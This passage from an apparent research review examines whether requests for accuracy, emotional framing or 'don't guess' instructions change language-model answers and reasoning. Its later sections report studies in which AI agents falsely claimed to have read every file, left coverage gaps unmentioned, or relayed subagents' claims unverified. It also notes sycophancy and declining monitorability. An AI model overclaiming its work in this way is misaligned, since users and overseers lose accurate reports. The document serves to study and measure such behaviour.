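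Some of the fearful sentences came close to stating the stakes, such as "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here", which was placed before a medical question. Scores on the medical questions stayed near the baseline, and strengthening the emotion from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" changed little.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the four models stayed within half a point of their original scores with each of the six emotions. The fourth, GPT-OSS, lost up to 1.8 points. Rewriting the problem lowered scores more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points, although some of that loss could come from rewrites that changed the problem's meaning.

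The researchers also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion for every question. But the program learned from thousands of questions with known answers, which a person typing a single request doesn't have.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that positive emotions made GPT-4o mini more accurate but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with encouragement written by people, and from 89% to 89.5% with encouragement written by a model. The study has no significance tests, and both gains are smaller than the variation in accuracy without added emotion, which ranged from 89% to 93% across the comparisons.

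To measure sycophancy, GPT-4o mini compared its own feedback on arguments, mathematics and poems with and without the emotional text, and picked the more positive version. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Model-written encouragement scored 0.61 to 0.73, so it made the feedback more favourable. Human-written encouragement, which had the larger gain in accuracy, scored only 0.39 to 0.53. The prompts that seemed to improve accuracy therefore mostly didn't make the model more flattering, and the results don't establish that the two effects go together.

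Confident wording can also affect the answer that follows it. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, ended trivia prompts with the start of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and let the model complete it. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 averaged 40% correct after expressions of certainty and 47% after expressions of doubt. On one set, it scored 63% with no added phrase, 56% after a phrase that admitted a need to double-check, and 42% after "I'm certain it's".

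For GPT-4, the difference on that set was only about 3 points (79% after phrases such as "I'm certain", 82% after hedges). These models are old, and the researchers wrote the confident words themselves. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of requests that lead a model to open with an assurance, because the model then predicts its answer from text that includes the assurance.

### Prompts that put accuracy first

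Some experiments ask for accuracy, but always along with something else. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, compared eight system prompts, standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One prompt put correctness first and warmth second. Compared with a minimal prompt that asked for direct answers, it lowered GPT-4o mini's score on GSM8K from 91.5% to 88.6% and raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 39.0% to 45.3%.

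With 1,319 problems, the standard error of each score is about 1 point, so both changes are fairly large. They go in opposite directions, as the effects of tone did. The request for warmth may explain part of GPT-4o mini's drop, because its mathematics score also fell steadily as other prompts asked for more warmth.

Llama's gain is no better evidence that asking for accuracy works. Its score rose much further, to 64.6%, with a prompt to be warm in every reply. Shi and colleagues think the detailed prompt probably helped by giving the model a structure for its reasoning. Someone who tested only the accuracy prompt might have credited the word "correctness" with a gain that other long instructions can also produce.

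Asking for accuracy may be more useful when something else in the prompt is making the model less accurate. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), users described themselves before asking factual questions, and some of these descriptions changed how often Claude models answered correctly. A system prompt that stated the model's purpose as giving "accurate, clear, and concise responses" reduced this effect. For one group of descriptions, the change in accuracy shrank from 22% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 89% to 58% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The prompt also told the models to focus on answering factual questions, which may matter more than the word "accurate". Both models are long out of date, but this is the clearest case in this report of such an instruction helping models keep their answers correct.

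### Instructions not to guess

Unlike "be accurate," "don't guess" gives the model an alternative when it lacks an answer. The model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by responding that the answer is not known. Abstaining can reduce the number of wrong answers even if the model can answer no more questions correctly and checks no more than before.

Say a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. After an instruction not to guess, it gets 66 right and 14 wrong, and declines 20. Errors have fallen by more than half, and the share of attempted answers that are right has risen from 70% to 82.5%, but the model gives four fewer correct answers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so a study should report right, wrong and declined answers separately.

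Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told three OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Only ten of the 50 test questions could be answered from the text supplied. For the other 40, the text lacked the answer or contained two contradictory sources, and some prompts also demanded a confident reply.

| Model | Unsupported answers before | Unsupported answers after | Abstentions before | Abstentions after |
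|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 42% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 30% | 76% |

The instruction worked very well, but the scoring makes better abstention look like a gain in knowledge. Hintsanen counts a correct abstention as accurate, so GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 62% to 98%. The number of questions it answered correctly fell from ten to nine, because it declined one that it had previously got right. GPT-4o also declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true rate of needless refusals could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The test also favours caution, since abstaining was the right response to four questions out of five, and most users ask a very different mix.

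Another test gave the models 100 general questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as an error. When told to abstain without evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined all 100 questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 62. This shows how well each model follows the instruction, but it doesn't show good judgement about what the model knows, because a model might have answered some of the questions correctly from memory.

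*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader test, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A system prompt describing when a model should not answer made both standard and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly reducing precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

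When a model abstains more often at the same precision, it also wrongly declines more questions. At 90% precision, a model that abstains 100 times wrongly declines 10 questions, and one that abstains 200 times wrongly declines 20. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend the prompt as a practical aid but doubt that it fixes the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. When one of them reasoned for longer, it answered more of the solvable problems correctly but became no better, and sometimes worse, at recognising the unsolvable ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so the pattern may not hold for current systems. Still, a test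 of accuracy on answerable questions can miss a growing tendency to guess.

Researchers can also measure guessing directly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, by calculating how often a model gives a wrong answer when it cannot give a correct one.

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all questions. A model that knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives 12 wrong answers. One that knows only 40 and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest gives 6 wrong answers, but half as many right ones as the first. An instruction not to guess can prevent far more errors in a model that guesses on half the questions it doesn't know than in one that already declines nearly all of them. In the second case, the main effect could be to suppress correct answers.

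## Measuring whether the model reasoned differently

A request for accuracy might make a model reason more carefully without raising its score, for example because its answers were already right or the questions were too hard for it. Researchers can look for this change in the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Longer reasoning is the weakest sign of extra care. Added checking steps, such as counting the days between two dates a second time, are better evidence. But a checking step counts as diligence only if it could have exposed a wrong answer, and few experiments test whether it could.

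### Longer reasoning

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* reports one of the closest tests of a request for more thought. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the products of chemical reactions. It learned first from reasoning written by a larger model, Kimi K3, and then from its own attempts in two further stages. After each stage, they gave it 5,000 reactions, eight times each, with and without an extra instruction. This began "Work through this carefully and at length" and told the model to consider several reaction pathways and check its product against the starting materials.

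| Training stage | Tokens, plain prompt | Tokens, "think more" | Accuracy, plain prompt | Change with "think more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 488 | 651 | 29.0% | −0.90 points |
| Second | 469 | 608 | 38.8% | −0.26 points |
| Third | 475 | 612 | 41.3% | −0.42 points |

With the instruction, the model wrote about 30% more at every stage but got no more answers right. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only at the first stage, where it came from answers that the scoring software could not read. Among readable answers at that stage, accuracy was 1.15 points higher with the instruction (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence of a benefit, because excluding unreadable answers means the two prompts are no longer compared on the same set of answers, and the later stages showed no such gain.

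An instruction to commit to the first well-supported conclusion shortened the reasoning by about 8% and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Moving the model away from its trained style in either direction seems to have reduced accuracy slightly. That style involved little checking. Before training, Qwen3-8B reconsidered its reasoning in every attempt, but Kimi K3's concise examples rarely included reconsideration, and after the first stage of training the model reconsidered in only 13% of attempts. The result may therefore not apply to models trained to check their work.

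Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tried a much more forceful instruction on larger reasoning models. They told the models to use maximum effort "with no shortcuts permitted", test their logic against edge cases, and write out every rejected hypothesis. They had tried several wordings and reported the one that worked best. On 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote 15% more reasoning and its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.8%, a gain of four or five problems that could easily be luck. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more, but its accuracy stayed level (73.8% and 73.9%). Neither the length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning nor its accuracy changed.

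These models got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so they had room to improve. Two of the three reasoned more when asked to be rigorous, which is evidence against the idea that such requests change only the tone. But the increase was modest and did not clearly improve accuracy.

Effort settings can change the amount of reasoning far more than a prompt does. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how much 14 models reasoned about factual questions to be answered from memory. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy was almost the same. GPT-5 gained a few points on questions that combine several facts when its effort went from low to medium. At high effort it wrote more than twice as much as at medium but gained nothing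 more.

More reasoning often made the models more willing to guess, even though most had instructions to answer only when sure. On one test, 95% of the new wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b gave at higher effort were to questions it had declined at lower effort. In one example, its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and the date was wrong. Grok-3 mini instead gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, mainly because it declined more questions.

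Accuracy stayed flat because a model that never learned a fact, and cannot look it up, won't find it by thinking for longer. Zhao and colleagues make this argument formally for facts that nobody could infer from the question or from general patterns. It applies less to questions where the model must combine facts it does know, which are the ones GPT-5 improved on. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones face the same limit when they work without a search tool.

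Mathematics and programming are different because each written step can produce a result the model did not have before. Rodionov and colleagues found that models reason less when the prompt contains irrelevant material, and that their accuracy usually falls too. With 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before each olympiad problem, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. On programming problems, placing an unrelated exchange before the question cut two models' reasoning by 42% and 73%, and each model's accuracy fell by 6 points.

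The irrelevant text may also reduce accuracy directly, so these losses don't show exactly how much the missing reasoning would have helped. However, in a closer look at 30 of the olympiad problems, the losses were mostly on the medium and hard ones, where extra work should help most. So the same increase in length may be useful work on a hard calculation, but may only add text before a guess on a question about an obscure date.

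### Checking steps

A reasoning model often has an answer long before it stops writing. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B first stated a possible answer after 574 tokens on average and wrote 4,689 in total. Much of the remaining text looks like checking, so researchers have tried to measure how much of it finds mistakes.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* used GPT-5 to label the reasoning steps of four models on mathematics problems. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections on earlier ones. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed it. All four models reflected most on MATH-500, which is easier than the competition problems in the study. The amount of checking is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a problem needs.

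The researchers then tested the models without the rechecks. Whenever a model began one, their software inserted the sentence "This result does not require further checking" and an instruction to move on. Although only a small minority of rechecks find mistakes, accuracy fell in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test set, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average for each model. When the software stopped only rechecks similar to earlier ones that had rarely found errors, average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points.

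The inserted sentence is much like an assurance phrase. Sentences that declared a result correct or moved the model on to the next step usually ended the recheck, while the weaker "No need to check" often did not. This shows how assurance could replace checking within the reasoning. However, the software inserted the assurance in this experiment, and it is unclear how often a request for accuracy leads a model to write one at that point.

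A prompt can also make a model use the language of checking without making it much more accurate. In the chemistry experiment, one prompt included an instruction to consider at least two possible products and look for errors in earlier steps. When the model was tested after the first training stage, this instruction made phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" 2.4 times as frequent, but accuracy was only 0.14 points higher, a difference well within chance. At the two later stages, accuracy was slightly lower with the instruction than without it. Even with the instruction, the phrases appeared only about once for every three answers, so the model may have done very little extra checking.

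### Whether a check could have changed the answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when nine openly available models settle on an answer. They split each model's reasoning into steps and measured the probability of the correct answer at the end of each step. To do this they used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible next token. If the correct answer's probability passed 0.3 before the text had stated that answer, they treated the model as already committed to it.

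Li and colleagues then looked for steps where the probability and the text conflicted on whether the model had reached the answer. In 58% of these mismatches, the probability also moved by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. They call these "confabulated steps", because the model seems to keep writing out reasoning after it has settled on an answer. They examined 1,704 such steps from 314 cases. The favoured answer did not change in any of them, and in 90.1% the probability moved by less than 0.001. They argue that real verification would have changed the answer at least a few times.

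The sampling method weakens this argument. A step entered the sample only if the probability barely moved. A check that overturned an answer would have moved it a lot, putting the step in another category. The sample was therefore almost bound to show stable answers.

The method also tracks the correct answer, to which the models gave an average probability of 0.85 during these steps. A sound check of a correct answer leaves the answer unchanged, so the logit lens would not detect such a check.

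Two further experiments provide better evidence. When Li and colleagues cut off the reasoning at a confabulated step, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut it off at a random step. Replacing the text of confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points (p = 0.78), while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Evidently, the models were no longer working out their answers in the confabulated steps. But deleting a sound recount of a correct total wouldn't change the answer either, so the experiments don't show that these steps couldn't have caught a mistake.

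A more informative test is to force a check and see whether wrong answers become right. Li and colleagues did this in a small side experiment by adding "Wait, let me verify each step" after the first round of reasoning and having the model write a correction. With 40 questions per test, the results varied widely. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on logic puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on another logic test.

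Some of the gains may not come from checking. Llama's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 0% to 40%, but guessing among four options should give about 25%. The zero suggests that the first round often ended without a usable answer, and the second round may only have supplied one.

Rodionov and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning that was shorter because the prompt contained irrelevant text from Shakespeare. They added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of that reasoning and let the model continue, with the Shakespeare either kept in the prompt or removed. The table shows the percentage of olympiad problems that each model solved.

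| Model | Shortened reasoning | Forced check, Shakespeare kept | Forced check, Shakespeare removed | Normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 74.5 |

When the Shakespeare was removed, the forced check recovered most of Gemma's loss but less than a quarter of Qwen's. When it was kept, the gains were about five and three problems out of 400, too few to distinguish from luck. Still, this is some evidence that a few words can trigger checking that corrects mistakes, at least in mathematics. However, the experimenters placed those words inside the model's reasoning, which users of chat products normally can't do, so a user's request to double-check may have a weaker effect.

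Zhao and colleagues tested the same method on factual questions, adding "Wait" whenever one of their openly available models was about to stop reasoning. Accuracy fluctuated with no consistent gain. Redoing a calculation can expose an arithmetic error, but a model can check a misremembered date only against the same memory.

A model can also report more confidence while checking less. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, it finished within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases, versus 21% without the irrelevant text, and it wrote "wait" less than half as often. When they asked it to rate its confidence in such reasoning, it gave the highest rating in 85% of cases with the irrelevant text and 41% without.

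The hypothesis predicts this pattern for requests for accuracy, although here irrelevant text caused it. The shift in confidence is smaller than it looks, because the model nearly always chose between the top two ratings, "Highly likely" and "Almost certain". The same experimental design could test requests for accuracy, since it holds the earlier reasoning fixed and changes only the prompt.

### Words of doubt and checking

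If the wording of the reasoning predicts whether the answer is right, a user could learn something from it without being able to judge each step. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, propose a simple measure that compares hedges with checking phrases, such as "let me verify":

hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges / (number of checking phrases + 1)

Reasoning with four hedges and one checking phrase has a ratio of 4/(1 + 1) = 2. With four hedges and seven checking phrases, the ratio is 4/(7 + 1) = 0.5. A high ratio means the model expressed doubts but did little that looks like resolving them.

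The test covered seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The ratio separated right from wrong answers about as well as the model's stated confidence did, with an AUC of 0.75 for each. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.79, so the wording of the reasoning contains information that the stated confidence lacks. The length of the reasoning did worse, with an AUC of 0.70.

They found that about a quarter of cases had no hedges in the reasoning, and the answers in those cases were right 96.1% of the time. But the ratio is zero whenever there are no hedges, however many checking phrases the text contains, so this result concerns the absence of doubt and can't be used to judge the value of checking. Much of the high accuracy may come from easy questions, which give a model little to be unsure about. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, with only seven hedge-free cases, four of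 them right.

The ratio could also stop predicting correctness if users try to influence it. Suppose "double-check your answer" makes a model write "let me verify" more often. The ratio would fall and the answer would look more reliable, whether or not the model verified anything. Pandey and colleagues measured the models' ordinary reasoning, so researchers studying requests for accuracy would first need to test whether the ratio still predicts correctness when a prompt includes such a request.

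Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, studied how phrases in a model's reasoning relate to its internal confidence. They added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning and recorded the probability the model gave to the option it chose. They then used regression to find which phrases went with higher or lower confidence across seven models and five question sets.

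Counterintuitively, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence. Fragments such as "let check" and "make sure didn't" were also counterintuitively associated with lower confidence, probably because models check when they are unsure. For many of the phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, the regression showed no link to accuracy. A phrase can therefore indicate how confident a model is without helping a reader judge whether the model is right.

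This result doesn't contradict *SELFDOUBT*, which counts all hedges together and compares them with correctness. If both results hold, a model can write many hedges, end up with a high probability for its chosen option, and be wrong more often than usual.

Ozaki and colleagues also tried to show that the phrases affect confidence. They told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and in a separate test told them to use such phrases. Calibration error fell in six of the seven models with the first instruction, but it also fell in five of the seven with the second. If the phrases were the main cause of overconfidence, the two instructions should have had opposite effects. Some of the improvement probably came from adding an instruction, regardless of what it said.

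### Asking the model to look again

Many people request accuracy after seeing an answer, by asking "Are you sure?" or telling the model to double-check. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* includes a large test of such follow-ups. It cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that models tend to change their answers when a user challenges them. The chemistry researchers sent the same follow-up whether the first answer was right or wrong, so it gave the model no information about the reaction.

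The table shows what happened after the third training stage, when 41.6% of first answers were right.

| Follow-up message | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review the work | 3.6% | 1.8% | 41.1% |
| "Please double-check", with a hint of a possible issue | 11.7% | 3.9% | 39.0% |
| The answer is incorrect | 32.3% | 6.4% | 31.9% |
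| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 30.1% | 5.8% | 32.4% |
| The answer is correct | 2.6% | 1.7% | 41.5% |

The request to double-check made the model fix more mistakes than the neutral review did, but also abandon more right answers. For every 1,000 reactions, the request led it to abandon about 49 of 416 right answers and correct about 23 of 584 wrong ones. A user who saw only one of the corrections would think the request worked well.

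Such a follow-up can do more harm when the first answers are better, because there are more right answers to lose. If a model that is right 90% of the time changed its answers at the same rates, its accuracy would fall to about 80%. A stronger model may well be better at keeping its right answers, so its rates could be much lower. In the chemistry model, though, further training increased the harm. Compared with a neutral review, the double-check message lowered accuracy by 0.3 points after the first stage and by 2.1 points after the third.

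The software removed the model's earlier reasoning before the follow-up, which made real checking harder. The model had only its previous final answer, so it could work through the reaction again but could not search its earlier steps for the mistake. Other products may keep or discard this reasoning, which could affect how well a follow-up works.

Larger and newer models can do much better when the follow-up names a procedure, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Romanov and Niederer's test. But that test used a question that Claude always got wrong at first, so it couldn't show whether the follow-up also turns right answers into wrong ones. A fair test of "Are you sure?" on current models needs a mix of right and wrong first answers and a count of changes in both directions.

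### Limits of visible reasoning

The methods in this section depend on the model's reasoning text, which users often can't see in full. Three of the seven models in the *SELFDOUBT* study provide only summaries of their reasoning. These summaries contained no hedges in 35% of cases, compared with 18% for the models that show their full reasoning. The models differ in other ways, but Pandey and colleagues think that summarising removes some of the hedges. It could also remove checks, so two summaries may differ because of how the company condensed the reasoning.

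Full reasoning text is also an incomplete record of how a model reasoned. In the models that Li and colleagues studied, the written text matched the logit lens on whether the model had reached the answer in only 62% of steps. The models often seemed to favour the answer well before writing it down. Readers can't see this from the text. When three language models labelled the mismatches using the text and some summary signals, their labels matched those from the internal measurements in only 24% of cases.

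Visible reasoning may also become less useful as evidence as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it. If such a model writes no extra checking steps when asked for accuracy, it may still have reasoned differently.

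## Comparing claims of care with records of work

When an AI agent uses tools, the software around the model logs which files the agent opened, which searches and tests it ran, and what came back. If the agent then writes that it read all 240 files, anyone can compare that claim with the log. This doesn't require guessing what the model intended, and it works even if the final answer happens to be right. Agents are therefore the clearest source of evidence on whether assurances are true.

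An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. In the date example, nobody can test "I have carefully verified this", but if the model had a calculator tool and wrote "I checked this with the calculator", the log would show whether it had used the tool. A log records what text reached the model, but it can't show how carefully the model used that text.

### Reviews that skip files

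*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test made up of five review tasks. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of a cloud system (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519). Each agent wrote a one-page brief and, as the prompt asked, described how it had scoped its review.

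Eight company models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four openly available models ran in Claude Code. Each model did every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Every task's files fitted within each company model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so those models didn't leave files unread for lack of room.

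To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file in the task. A file counted as touched if a tool returned at least one of those lines to the model. This rule is very lenient, since one such line was enough even for a long file. Even so, 774 runs (67.9%) left at least one file untouched.

A judge model then compared the agent's reply and report with the list of untouched files. Of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 409 (52.8%), didn't mention the gap in 213 (27.5%), and acknowledged the gap in 152 (19.6%). The table gives the number of runs for seven of the models.

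| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

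Grok-4.6 made few false statements but usually didn't mention the gap in its coverage, so counting only false statements would make it look much more candid than it was. The distinction between claiming full coverage and implying it is the least certain part of the judging. The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about that distinction.

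Some overclaims were extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other replies were literally true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents.

An agent can sensibly read only some of the files for a one-page brief, as long as it says so. In another proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called a group of 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". The user could then ask it to read the rest.

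Agents' claims of full coverage were hardly related to how much they had read, so users could infer almost nothing about an agent's reading from its claim. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material were about as likely to claim a complete review as those that had read almost all of it.

These rates don't show how often agents overclaim in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The prompt asked for a statement of scope, which drew out claims that an agent might not otherwise have made.

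### What the unread files contained

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a payments function that checked permission for only the first account in a batch. Agents missed 58.2% of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. The difference comes mainly from what the agents read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to find it had reached the model, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

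Runs that admitted a gap did even worse, missing 76.8%. Many of these were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find, so the figure doesn't mean that candid agents are less competent. An admission isn't a sign of a better review, but with it, users know not to assume the work is sound just because no problems were reported.

Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Agents could also read a defect and miss it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, approved the proof, and said they had checked the argument line by line. The log would show that the model had read the file. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but have not established, that the model recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one it was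 given.

### When agents must delegate

Some agents can start subagents, which are separate model sessions that each do part of the job. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five tasks. They told the models either to use subagents for substantial parts of the work or to do everything alone, with 600 runs for each instruction.

| Measure | Working alone | Using subagents |
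|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete runs that claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

All 600 agents told to delegate did so, and none of the others did. The instruction also led to much better reviews. This is strong evidence that current models follow instructions that name a concrete way of working, and that such instructions can actually make them work more carefully.

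Disclosure did not improve. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose in the Claude models and stayed near 100% in the GPT models. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Users were better off overall, but an agent that had delegated and missed something was less likely to say so in its report.

The two sets of incomplete reviews may not be directly comparable. Delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and those that remained could have had smaller gaps that were easier to overlook. The main agent may also simply have repeated what its subagents told it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports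 its tests of a model.)

### Searching for every match

Agents differ widely in whether they disclose gaps. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document in a large collection that meets a condition, such as every medical paper that reports kidney injury as a reaction to a drug. The ten tasks cover fact-checking, programming, law and medicine, and about 5% of the documents in each collection are correct answers. Each agent did each task on ten random halves of the collection, for 100 runs per agent.

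GPT-6.1-Sol found 62.8% of the matching documents and GPT-6-Astra found 69.6%, both running in OpenAI's Codex software. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, found 81.9%. The agents had trouble mostly with searching. When the researchers gave them only 100 documents per task, half of them matches, all three separated the matches from the rest very well.

The Codex agents usually read a small sample, wrote a program with rules for spotting matches, and ran it over the whole collection. In one run on 290,956 short texts, GPT-6.1-Sol never read 98.9% of them. Its program did process those texts, and about three quarters of the correct answers the agent found were among them. But the rules missed many other matches. GPT-6.1-Sol's recall fell from 80% to 48.4% as the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to the whole.

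Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among subagents that read the documents, and its recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%. It processed 2.56 times as many tokens as the collections contained, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 times for the Codex agents. A simple program that had the cheaper GPT-6-Luna read every document reached 80.8% recall for less than a tenth of Opus 5.5's cost, though with more false matches.

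Zhang and colleagues then checked whether each agent's final message mentioned that the search might be incomplete. In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the message did not. Opus 5.5, which searched most thoroughly, was also by far the most open about what it might have missed. It said that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs, and in another 27 it mentioned only a limitation of some kind.

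The Codex figure includes tasks with collections small enough for the model to have read in full, where there may have been no gap to admit. The prompt also asked only for a list of matches, not how the agent had searched, so most of these runs probably left something out without stating anything false. But a user who asked for every match would naturally assume the list was complete.

The models and the software varied together in MExAS, so either could explain the difference. OverclaimBench helps separate them because it ran seven models in Claude Code. Those models disclosed the gap in 15% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) to 41% (Claude Opus 5) of their incomplete runs, so the model matters even when the software is the same. OpenAI's models had similar rates in both studies. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench disclosed the gap in 6% of their incomplete runs, and the newer OpenAI models in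 MExAS did so in 8% of all runs.

### One missing fact and one available check

People can disagree about how much work a large review requires. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, removed that ambiguity by using small artificial puzzles that a single tool call could settle. The prompt forbade unstated assumptions, defined a missing value as "unknown, not false", and specified where to look it up.

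In one type of puzzle, a table lists five candidates, and a candidate qualifies only if every required field is "yes". Suppose Ana has "yes" in every field, while Ben has "yes" in all but one, which is missing. If the missing value is "no", only Ana qualifies. If it is "yes", both qualify, and the correct reply is that there is no single established answer. A model that names Ana without looking up Ben's missing value has made an unsupported claim, even if Ana turns out to be the right answer.

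Bronder therefore gave each puzzle a pair of hidden worlds. The model is given the same table in both, but the missing value makes its answer right in one and wrong in the other. A program fills in the visible table with each permitted value. If the correct answer changes with the value but the model gave a definite answer, the program marks the claim as unsupported. This check doesn't depend on which hidden world is real, so a lucky guess doesn't count as careful work.

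In an earlier experiment with 64 such puzzles, Qwen3-32B made 21 unsupported claims. Ten were wrong and eleven were right by luck, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed those eleven. When a program responded to each unsupported claim by fetching the missing value, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept all eleven right ones.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B made 33 unsupported claims in 512 responses, or about 6%. It used the tool to check in 469 responses. Gemma 4 31B used the tool in all 512 and made no unsupported claims. This shows that a model can check every time when it has clear instructions and an easy way to follow them. The comparison doesn't show which model family is more careful, because both models are fairly small and each had its own prompt format.

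Qwen's failures were also inconsistent. Bronder ran each of the 256 prompts twice, and of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported claim, 29 did so in only one run. A user who sees the model check its answer once can't assume that it will check the next time it gets the same prompt.

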